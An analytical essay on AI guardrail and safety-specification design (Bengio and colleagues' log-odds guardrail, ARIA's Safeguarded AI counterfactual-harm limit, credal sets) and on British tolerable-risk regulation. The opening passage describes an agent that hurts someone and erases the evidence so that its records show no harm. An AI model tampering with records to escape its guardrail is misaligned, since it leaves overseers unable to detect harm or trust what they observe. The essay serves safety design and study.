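The guardrail learns about harm from records, which an agent might be able to falsify. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about whether harm occurs with a theory about whether the record shows harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories give the same probabilities to everything the agent observes, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data the agent collects. But only the first theory would count an action as harmful if it hurt somebody and erased the evidence.

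The maximum has a clear advantage over the average in this case. Suppose the theory about real harm has a posterior of 0.005 and the theory about records has nearly all the rest. Suppose also that the action would certainly cause harm that the record wouldn't show. The average probability of harm is 0.005, below a limit of 0.01, so a guardrail using the average would allow the action. With α = 0.001, the set includes both theories, the upper probability is one, and the guardrail refuses. If tampering itself is also harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt even when it would hurt nobody directly.

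The protection may last only until the first success. Suppose the record wrongly shows no harm. If the theory about real harm gave this record a probability of 0.01 and the theory about records gave it 0.99, Bayes' rule cuts the posterior of the theory about real harm from 0.005 to about 0.00005, which removes that theory from the set.

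## Measuring harm against doing nothing: two AI safety designs

Stopping was always safe in the bandit experiment, but in many real decisions, refusing an action also leaves somebody at risk. Suppose a patient has a blood clot, and an AI system proposes a drug that dissolves clots but may cause fatal bleeding. The patient dies with probability 0.05 without the drug and 0.02 with it. If harm means death and the tolerance ε is 0.01, the threshold rule forbids giving the drug. Waiting also exceeds the tolerance, but if it is the default action, it happens anyway, and the refusal raises the patient's risk of death by 0.03.

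A tolerance of 0.02 would permit the drug, but it would also permit giving the drug to a patient whose risk without it was only 0.001. A more promising remedy is to count only the harm that doing nothing would have avoided. Two AI safety designs do this, but they can produce different decisions about this drug.

### ARIA's specification

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) gives an example of a specification for an AI controller. It limits the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

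$$P\big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_v(\text{AI}) \wedge \neg\,\text{Harmed}_v(\text{nothing})\big) < 10^{-4}$$

To calculate the probability, the world model takes one possible version of everything uncertain, such as the weather or how a patient's body will react. Using that same version both times, it predicts what happens to each person v with the AI in control and what happens if the AI does nothing. The version counts as harmful if anyone is harmed in the first case but not in the second.

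The specification measures harm against doing nothing, so the death of a patient who would have died of the clot anyway doesn't count against the drug. Doing nothing always passes, so the AI always has at least one permitted option. The specification also never requires the AI to act, however dangerous doing nothing is.

It gives no credit for deaths prevented, either. The drug could reduce deaths from 5 in 100 to 2 in 100 in more than one way:

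| Per 100 patients | Die either way | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug | ARIA's measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug only helps | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The drug helps some and kills others | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.02 |

Write Hₐ for harm if the AI acts and H₀ for harm if it does nothing. For a single patient, the measure is:

$$P(H_a \wedge \neg H_0) = P(H_a) - P(H_0) + P(H_0 \wedge \neg H_a)$$

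The last term is the probability that the drug saves the patient. Adding it back cancels the credit a simple subtraction would give for this. ARIA's measure is therefore at least the net change in risk and at most the ordinary probability of harm.

In the second row of the table, the specification forbids a drug that, as far as anyone can tell in advance, raises every patient's chance of survival from 95% to 98%. That seems too strict, since a well-informed patient would want the drug. The specification is easier to defend when the AI saves some people by endangering others. If a power-grid controller moves a blackout from one district to another, the people it hurts can object that they would have been fine if it had done nothing, and pointing to the number of people saved elsewhere may not be an adequate reply.

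The limit also applies to the probability that at least one person is harmed. If a controller adds an independent risk of one in a billion for each of a million people, that probability is about 0.001, ten times the limit.

### What no trial can show

A randomised trial can't distinguish between the two rows of the table. Each patient either receives the drug or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Even with unlimited patients, we would learn only the two death rates, 0.05 and 0.02, and ARIA's measure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.02. Knowledge of how the drug works might narrow that range, but the result would depend on the world model as well as the data.

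Richens, Beard and Thompson argue in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened must conflict with basic intuitions in some cases. For example, if a patient takes the drug and dies of the clot, the record shows a death after treatment, but the drug didn't cause it. They also show that standard machine-learning algorithms that can't reason about counterfactuals are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after changes in the data distribution. So it is hard to define harm or avoid it without counterfactuals, even though the data may leave them uncertain.

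A credal set can represent this uncertainty by including both accounts of the drug. The upper probability of harm on ARIA's measure is then 0.02, and the drug fails. ARIA wanted its modelling language to cover both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. One construction it suggests uses credal sets, which are convex sets of distributions.

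David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, developed this further in a revised version of the thesis. Developers usually test a model on a finite list of questions or ask skilled users to provoke bad behaviour, but they learn little from either method about situations that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of unsafe outcomes that held for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, which amounts to the unanimity test. One proposed method was to search adversarially for the worst way of resolving the unknowns that have no probabilities.

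### What happens after a refusal

ARIA's design uses doing nothing only as a standard of comparison. As with the vehicle controllers, an action is permitted only if a backup controller could very probably return the system to a safe state afterward. If a verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup controller takes over.

For the patient with the clot, the backup might be an older treatment with well-known risks, which would be better than leaving the clot alone. Under the revised thesis, a system should have a backup policy that meets the specification in a wider range of situations but does the task less well. Such a backup reduces the harm caused by refusal, provided somebody has built it and shown that it works.

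ARIA dealt with benefits separately. Its 2024 thesis proposed that groups of affected people decide whether each system should go ahead, using the calculated guarantees to make sure expected benefits exceeded risks. A system would have to pass this test and also stay within the limit on harm.

### ARIA's change of course

The programme originally had a political aim as well as a technical one. ARIA wanted to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would check the consequences of another system's actions against an agreed specification. The revised thesis argued that rival developers could rationally agree to this if the work took less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

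In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), ARIA announced that it had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop would probably soon exist anyway. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed.

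Under Ammann's May 2026 thesis, the programme moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also stops pushing for a consensus on gatekeepers, because timely international agreement has become less likely. It now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Ammann keeps most of the technical design. A specification can still limit harm relative to doing nothing, the modelling language should handle both kinds of uncertainty, and a certified system can combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup. Neither reason for the change is evidence against the specification. But without an agreement to require such guarantees, developers will probably adopt them only where customers or regulators ask for them.

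### A limit on log-odds

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the second design, an AI system that answers questions with probabilities. Giving an answer can be a dangerous action. For instance, telling somebody how likely a chemical process is to work could help them make a poison.

The designers first choose a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail asks the predictor for the probability of H if it releases the answer, p₁, and if it withholds the answer, p₀. It then compares their log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The guardrail withholds the answer if:

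$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

Raising the log-odds by α multiplies the odds by e^α, which is about 1.105 when α is 0.1. At that value, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1 in a million to 1.11 in a million. It also blocks one that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.526, an increase in risk more than 200,000 times as large.

| Probability of harm if the guardrail withholds the answer | Probability at which it starts to withhold | Increase |
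|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.105 in a million | 0.0000001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.009 |

For rare harms, α effectively limits the percentage increase in risk. This makes the guardrail very strict about catastrophes that are unlikely without the AI, and much more lenient when harm is already fairly likely. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 would do the opposite, permitting a rise from 1 in a million to 9,000 in a million but forbidding everything in the last three rows.

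To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues raise any probability below a chosen floor to that floor before taking logarithms, and lower very high probabilities in the same way. For very rare harms, this can hide large relative increases. If the floor is 1 in a million, a rise from 1 in a billion to 900 in a billion makes no difference. The floor therefore works as a small absolute tolerance, and designers would have to set it as carefully as α.

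In the clot example, this test permits the drug under both accounts of how it works, because the drug lowers the probability of death from 0.05 to 0.02 either way. The test requires only those two probabilities, which a randomised trial can estimate. But it lacks the special protection that ARIA's specification gives to people who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing.

### One posterior instead of a credal set

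The 2026 guardrail uses a single posterior that averages over all the theories. It doesn't apply the threshold rule, because it has no credal set and takes no maximum. This differs from the group's earlier harm bounds and from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, in which Bengio and colleagues proposed blocking an action if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. In the new design, an alarming interpretation raises the average but doesn't automatically block the action.

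Averaging avoids the α set's problems with duplicate and improbable theories, and nobody has to decide which theories are plausible enough to include. Its main drawback is that the average can hide a serious warning. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.01 if the guardrail withholds an answer. If the guardrail releases it, the probability is 0.005 under a theory with a posterior of 0.9, and 0.05 under a theory with a posterior of 0.1. The average after release is 0.0095, so the guardrail releases the answer, even though this makes harm five times as likely if the second theory is correct. With α = 0.1, the guardrail would withhold the answer only if the second theory's posterior were at least about 0.13. As with the valve at the chemical plant, the decision depends on the weights.

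The log-odds scale compensates for some of this when harm is rare. Suppose one theory implies that an answer would certainly cause a disaster, and all the others imply that it would make no difference. If the background risk is 1 in a million, and the floor is no higher than that, the guardrail withholds the answer once the first theory has a posterior of about 1 in 10 million, so that theory can almost veto the answer by itself. If the background risk is 0.5, the guardrail withholds the answer only once the theory's posterior reaches about 0.05.

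### Taking the difference under each distribution

Someone who wanted the protection of a credal set could apply a limit to the increase in risk under every distribution. The order of the calculation then matters. Suppose doctors don't know whether the patient's clot is small or large, and each possibility gives a different model:

| Model | Probability of death without the drug | With the drug | Change |
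|---|---|---|---|
| Small clot | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.01 |
| Large clot | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

The upper probability of death is 0.10 without the drug and 0.04 with it. The drug doubles the risk if the clot is small, and the largest increase under any one model is 0.01. Subtracting the upper probabilities hides this increase, because it gives a reduction of 0.06.

Subtracting upper probabilities can never overstate the highest change, but it can understate it. Let D be the highest change under any distribution. Under each distribution p, the probability of harm from acting is the probability of harm from doing nothing plus the change:

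$$p(H_a) = p(H_0) + \big[p(H_a) - p(H_0)\big] \le \overline{P}(H_0) + D$$

This holds for every p, so it also holds for the highest value of the left side:

$$\overline{P}(H_a) - \overline{P}(H_0) \le D$$

The error comes from using one model to judge the drug and another to judge waiting. Maximality avoids it by comparing two actions under the same distribution.

Taking the difference correctly can also make the rule much less conservative. Suppose a storm will hurt somebody with a probability between 0.001 and 0.05, whatever a grid controller does, and a routine command adds 0.00001 to that probability under every distribution. With ε = 0.01, the threshold rule forbids the command because the storm alone brings the upper probability of harm to 0.05. If the limit applies to the increase instead, the uncertainty about the storm cancels out and the command is permitted, since 0.00001 is far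 below 0.01.

It doesn't cancel out for the clot. With a limit of 0.005 on the increase, the small-clot model rules out the drug, although the drug would prevent far more deaths if the clot were large. Dalrymple's revised thesis points to a rule by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung that handles this case differently. Their rule, minimax weighted expected regret, calculates how much worse each action does than the best available one under each distribution, then multiplies this regret by the distribution's weight. It picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

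If avoiding death is all that matters, the drug's regret is 0.01 for a small clot and 0 for a large one, while waiting has a regret of 0 for a small clot and 0.06 for a large one. With equal weights, the rule selects the drug. If the large-clot model has a tenth of the other's weight, the highest weighted regret for waiting falls to 0.006, below the drug's 0.01, and the rule selects waiting. This method treats waiting as an action with its own risks, which seems right for this patient, but the choice again depends on the weights.

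### A second limit for the whole deployment

A limit on each answer still allows many small increases in the probability of harm. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.099, all of them pass at α = 0.1. If the increases add up, the probability of harm can rise from 1 in a million to about 1 in 50.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the whole deployment. It caps how much higher the log-odds of harm can be when the predictor operates behind its guardrail than when it withholds every answer. They acknowledge that keeping each answer within its own limit doesn't guarantee that the total stays within A_safe. A developer would have to show how the increases from individual answers combine, and could then divide the total limit among the answers, as vehicle planners divide a risk budget among steps.

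A predictor counts as dangerous if its deployment would exceed A_safe. The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by how well they fit the training objective and defines R as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

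Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

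They offer that figure only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. A predictor that misinterprets one common sign of distress might misjudge thousands of messages for the same reason, without any hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues also say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would show that R is large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

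The theorem also doesn't show that the limits are strict enough. The paper instead assumes that a predictor matching the posterior exactly would stay within A_safe when operating behind the guardrail.

### Which default?

Bengio and colleagues state that their test assumes withholding is the conservative option and leads to inaction. They say that if withholding is itself risky, the limit needs a separate analysis, and a system that takes actions needs a cautious default policy.

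The choice of default can reverse the result. Suppose an AI system's command to a power grid has a 0.02 probability of causing harm, and α is 0.1:

| What happens if the AI does nothing | Probability of harm | Change in log-odds from the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls the grid | 0.3 | −3.04 | permitted |
| An older automatic controller takes over | 0.019 | +0.05 | permitted |
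| Human operators take over | 0.015 | +0.29 | blocked |

An action passes the test more easily when doing nothing is more dangerous. If nobody else controls the grid, even a command with a 0.32 probability of harm passes, because it raises the log-odds of harm by only 0.09 compared with doing nothing. The test doesn't check whether a third option would be safer than both.

An AI system can also make doing nothing more dangerous over time. Suppose a hospital relies on one for so long that it no longer employs anyone who can choose the right dose. Withholding an answer might once have carried a risk of 0.02, but now the risk is 0.3. The limit on each answer uses the new figure, so it is now much more lenient. The limit on the whole deployment is better here, because it compares the result with a history in which the AI never answered and the hospital presumably kept its staff. ARIA's specification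 has the same advantage if "doing nothing" covers the whole time the controller operates.

Refusing to answer may also reveal something. If a guardrail answers questions about processes that fail but refuses questions about those that work, the person asking can learn from the refusals which ones to try. A good predictor would include this risk in p₀, but answering would then look less harmful by comparison. Refusing a whole class of questions, including the harmless ones, would reveal less.

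These problems weaken one practical argument for the threshold rule, which is that a regulator can enforce it without relying on the operator's account of the benefits. Under either relative design, the regulator also needs to know how much harm would occur without the AI, and an operator can get a risky system approved by exaggerating that harm. The regulator can limit this by choosing the default before the operator applies and by requiring evidence about the default's risks as well as the AI's.

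## British limits on tolerable risk: a ceiling with benefits weighed below it

British safety regulators set a ceiling on risk that benefits can't normally override. An operator below the ceiling must still keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The framework grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. In 2001 HSE extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE is now reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the framework's principles.

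### Three bands

The limits apply to one person's risk of death in a year.

| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | reduce the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth |
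| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | keep the risk low, though regulators seldom ask for more |

HSE regards a risk above the ceiling as unacceptable whatever the benefits. But it makes exceptions, such as for emergency crews saving lives, and it calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

On its own, the ceiling works like the threshold rule. The middle band corrects one oddity of that rule, that reductions in risk below the tolerance don't count. In Britain, the chemical plant operator who chose the middle valve setting would have to show that the cost of the safest setting was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

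Most operators never do this calculation. HSE expects them to follow established good practice, and assumes that whoever adopted the practice struck a reasonable balance between cost and risk. The calculation matters when good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit.

### Gross disproportion

The test for the middle band comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required the mine's owner to take precautions so far as was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner can leave out a precaution only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the burden of averting it.

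The courts haven't said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE has no formula for it. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for workers, so an operator would have to pay up to three times what a measure was worth. For members of the public, the factor was 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high.

Suppose a factory has 100 workers who all face the same risk, and a proposed guard on its machines would halve it. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, on the basis that an average person would pay about £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk. The table shows what the factory must do if the guard costs £25,000 or £400,000 a year.

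| Yearly risk per worker | Risk with the guard | Value of the risk removed, per year | Guard costs £25,000 | Guard costs £400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 (unacceptable) | 0.0008 | £80,000 | must fit it | must fit it, find another remedy or stop |
| 0.0002 (tolerable) | 0.0001 | £10,000 | must fit it | may refuse |
| 0.0000008 (broadly acceptable) | 0.0000004 | £40 | may refuse | may refuse |

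In the middle row, the cheaper guard costs 2.5 times what it is worth, which is within the factor of 3, so the factory must fit it even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The expensive guard costs 40 times what it is worth, so the factory need not fit it. In the top row, the expensive guard costs five times what it is worth. The factory could leave it out under the middle band's test, but because of the ceiling it cannot use the guard's cost as a reason to do so.

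In the middle row, benefits affect the decision through the cost of the guard. Suppose most of the £400,000 is lost output, because the guard slows the machines down. HSE counts productivity losses that result directly from a safety measure as part of its cost, so a more valuable product makes the guard more costly and a refusal to fit it easier to justify. In the top row, the value of the product makes no difference.

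Many other benefits don't count in either row. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a government taskforce, notes that the test doesn't explicitly include wider benefits to society. HSE gives the example of a railway whose higher fares might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. The railway doesn't have to consider this, although the government properly could. An operator's calculation can therefore leave out harm caused by refusal.

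The factors also affect the implied price of harm. With a factor of 3, an operator must spend up to £3 million to prevent one death, and with a factor of 10, up to £10 million. Above the ceiling, there is no limit on what the operator must spend unless it closes the plant.

Because the limit applies to each person separately, an operator could try to meet it by spreading the risk over more people. If the factory in the top row hired another 100 workers and gave everyone half the hours, each would face a risk of 0.0008, below the ceiling. The expected number of deaths would still be 0.16 a year. HSE prevents this by assessing a hypothetical worker with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as a 40-hour week, however often the real workers change.

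### Accidents that kill many people

A site can meet a limit on individual risk even if a single accident there could kill dozens of people. HSE therefore has a second ceiling for major industrial sites. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

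Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of releasing a gas cloud that would kill 50 of its 1,000 neighbours, and the wind determines which 50. Each neighbour's annual risk of death is 1 in 80,000, well inside the tolerable band, but the plant still exceeds the second ceiling.

HSE's figure covers only one size of accident. A simple way to extend it is to divide the permitted frequency by ten for each tenfold rise in deaths, which gives 1 in 50,000 a year for 500 deaths. This keeps the expected number of deaths from accidents of each size at 0.01 a year, so a death in a large accident counts no more than a death in a small one. A regulator who thinks disasters do extra damage to society would need a steeper reduction.

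Separate limits of this kind partly answer the complaint that the threshold rule ignores severity. They still distinguish severity only in steps, so an accident that kills 49 people doesn't count under a limit that starts at 50 deaths.

### Which estimate has to be below the limit?

HSE builds caution into its assumptions about who is at risk. For a nuclear site, its assessors might imagine a child who never leaves the nearest house, a person who eats as much of the most contaminated local food as is plausible, and a person who stands at the point of highest dose throughout a release in the worst weather. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes the event will happen and considers only its consequences. These assumptions are upper values, although HSE restricts them to scenarios it finds credible.

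Nuclear regulators are less cautious in estimating the frequency of accidents. The three-band framework is central to the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Its assessment principles call for conservative assumptions when engineers analyse the faults that a plant's design must withstand, but for best estimates when they add up the risk from all possible accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose mean estimates for the numerical goals in its 1986 policy statement on safety.

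The choice can reverse a decision when the estimates are wide. Suppose analysts describe their uncertainty about a neighbour's yearly risk with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk is normally distributed. If the 95th percentile is k times the median, the mean is:

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln k}{1.645}$$

The table compares three figures with the public ceiling of 10 in 100,000, assuming a median of 3 in 100,000. Risks in the table are per 100,000.

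| 95th percentile as a multiple of the median | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Figures below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.7 | 9 | all three |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 30 | median and mean |
| 30 | 3 | 25 | 90 | median only |

The median is hard to defend as a "best estimate". If the analysts' distribution is right, the neighbour's overall probability of death is the mean, which in the bottom row is more than eight times the median. A regulator who uses the mean is applying an ordinary chance constraint. Using the 95th percentile comes closer to the threshold rule but still ignores the most pessimistic 5% of the distribution, whereas the threshold rule ignores only probabilities that nobody finds plausible.

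In the bottom row, about two thirds of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, which analysts usually know least about. If they largely guessed the shape of that top 5%, the mean isn't much better supported than the weights on the chemical plant's three models.

Multiplying upper values together can also greatly overstate a risk. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent quantities, each with a 95th percentile ten times its median. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile for all three gets 1,000 times the median risk. The true 95th percentile of the product is only about 54 times the median, and the analyst's figure has roughly a 1 in 450 chance of being too low. HSE acknowledges this danger, noting that fixed limits on individual risk often lead in practice to decisions based on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality.

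### Too much caution below the ceiling

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argues that British nuclear regulation has become far too cautious. ONR gives each of its nine numerical targets an upper and a lower level, based on the ceiling and the broadly acceptable level. For radiation, it converts risks into doses by assuming that every millisievert, a unit of dose, adds 0.005% to a person's chance of dying of cancer. On this assumption, the legal limit for workers of 20 millisieverts a year corresponds to HSE's ceiling of 1 in 1,000.

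At the lower end, a risk of 1 in a million corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts. This is less than a hundredth of the 2.7 millisieverts or so that people in Britain receive on average each year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. Some critics of the standard radiation model think that such small doses do no harm. ONR's lower level relies on the standard model, which is more pessimistic than theirs. The threshold rule would also use the more pessimistic model, although international radiation experts defend the standard model as the best available tool.

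The lower level is supposed to tell inspectors when to stop asking for further safety improvements. According to the taskforce, operators and regulators treat it as a target instead. ONR's principles also became stricter in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

In one of the taskforce's examples, the designers of a reactor added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by about a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert, the filters lowered a person's risk of death by about 5 in a billion a year. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death from cancer at £2 million, twice its usual figure. At that value, the filters were worth £100 a year for 10,000 neighbours, or £1,000 with a gross disproportion factor of 10. The gross disproportion test, properly applied, would have excused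 the designers from fitting them. The fault seems to lie more in how people apply the framework than in the ceiling, which had no bearing on the filters.

The taskforce nevertheless wants to replace the test with one that asks whether a measure is "proportionate". The law firm Burges Salmon points to some judicial support for this in *Baker v Quantum*, where the court called gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. If "proportionate" came to mean that a measure must be worth at least what it costs, the factory in the middle row could refuse even the £25,000 guard.

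In its March 2026 response, the UK government promised legislation on proportionality and an expert panel that was due to report on tolerable nuclear risk by June. The government ruled out changing HSE's numerical boundaries for other industries. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that, by late September, some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. ONR planned to publish its revised principles in December, according to a 2026 nuclear-news article about its invitation to industry and the public to help shape them.

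The United States may go further and drop its duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). The dose limits would remain, though some workers could exceed them in special circumstances. Supporters of the proposal complain that nobody agrees on what is "reasonable" and that the duty has forced companies to take ever stricter precautions. But removing it would leave only the limits, so operators would no longer have to reduce doses already below them. If Britain did the same, an operator could let a worker's yearly dose rise from 1 to 19 millisieverts to save a trivial sum, even though the estimated risk would rise too.

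### Numerical limits for frontier AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) asked whether developers of the most capable AI systems should adopt limits like these. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Developers had mostly used capability thresholds instead, which specify the capabilities at which a system needs stronger safeguards.

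Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they limit what people care about. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a system. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates improved.

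Developers who follow this advice still depend on the unreliable estimate, but at an earlier stage. Suppose the limit on a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, and experts' estimates for systems with a certain capability run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. A developer who goes by the middle of that range, about 1 in 100,000, will allow the capability, while the threshold rule, which goes by the highest estimate, would forbid it. The advice still helps, because the developer makes this choice before a particular release is at stake, and testers can measure a capability more easily than a probability.

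Several prominent measures from 2025 put numbers on severity but not on probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised that April, covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its capability thresholds determine when safeguards are necessary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from September, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. HSE's criterion for industrial accidents starts at 50 deaths and sets a maximum frequency, whereas the Californian law refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk.

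The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes a little further. Developers who sign it must define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. The code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining them. The Act also imposes stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues recommend using such thresholds only as a first filter, because the amount of computation is a poor guide to risk.

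Extending HSE's second ceiling to AI shows why a limit on probability would be hard to apply. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a catastrophe that kills 5 million people is 1 in 500 million a year. HSE intended its criterion only for major industrial sites, so this figure is only an illustration. But no developer could show that a risk was that low using estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000. A regulator who applied the threshold rule would therefore have to forbid the system. Relying on a middle estimate instead would leave the limit with no real effect.

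### Should any benefit override the ceiling?

HSE sets a ceiling mainly because cost-benefit analysis does not limit the risk that one person may have to bear. This reason resembles the argument based on the rights of the faulty machine's neighbours. It is stronger for people who have little choice about the risk, and HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

The ceiling also places little burden on British industry. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite". A few workers may face much greater danger than the average, and they are the people a ceiling protects. But where nearly everyone is already below the ceiling, most of the improvement in safety has to come from the duty to keep reducing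 risk.

Benefits already helped to determine the ceiling itself. HSE derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control. It also advises against new housing near a major chemical plant if the residents' risk would be above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the general limit for the public. One reason is that refusing permission for a new estate costs much less than making an existing one safe. A ceiling chosen this way reflects a judgement about typical costs and benefits, and an unusual case may deserve a different answer.

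Suppose 20 workers at a nuclear power station each have a 1.1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal injury every year, instead of 1 in 1,000. The extra risk is 0.002 expected deaths a year, worth £2,000 at HSE's value for preventing a death, or £20,000 if that value is multiplied by 10. The taskforce estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Closing a reactor like that because of the extra risk would be very hard to justify, even to the 20 workers.

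ONR's policy avoids this result in most cases. A plant above an upper level, other than the two legal limits on dose, may keep running if no reasonably practicable remedy is available in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. This compromise is sensible for a small excess that engineers know how to fix, but it would be a poor one for a risk that nobody knows how to reduce, because the exception could then last indefinitely.

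Operators have a reason to exaggerate the benefits, so it also matters who grants the exception. The UK government plans to let ONR consider energy supply, national security and economic growth in its work. This would leave the judgement with a body that doesn't profit from the plant, but it would also expose the regulator to pressure from a government that wants the plant built.
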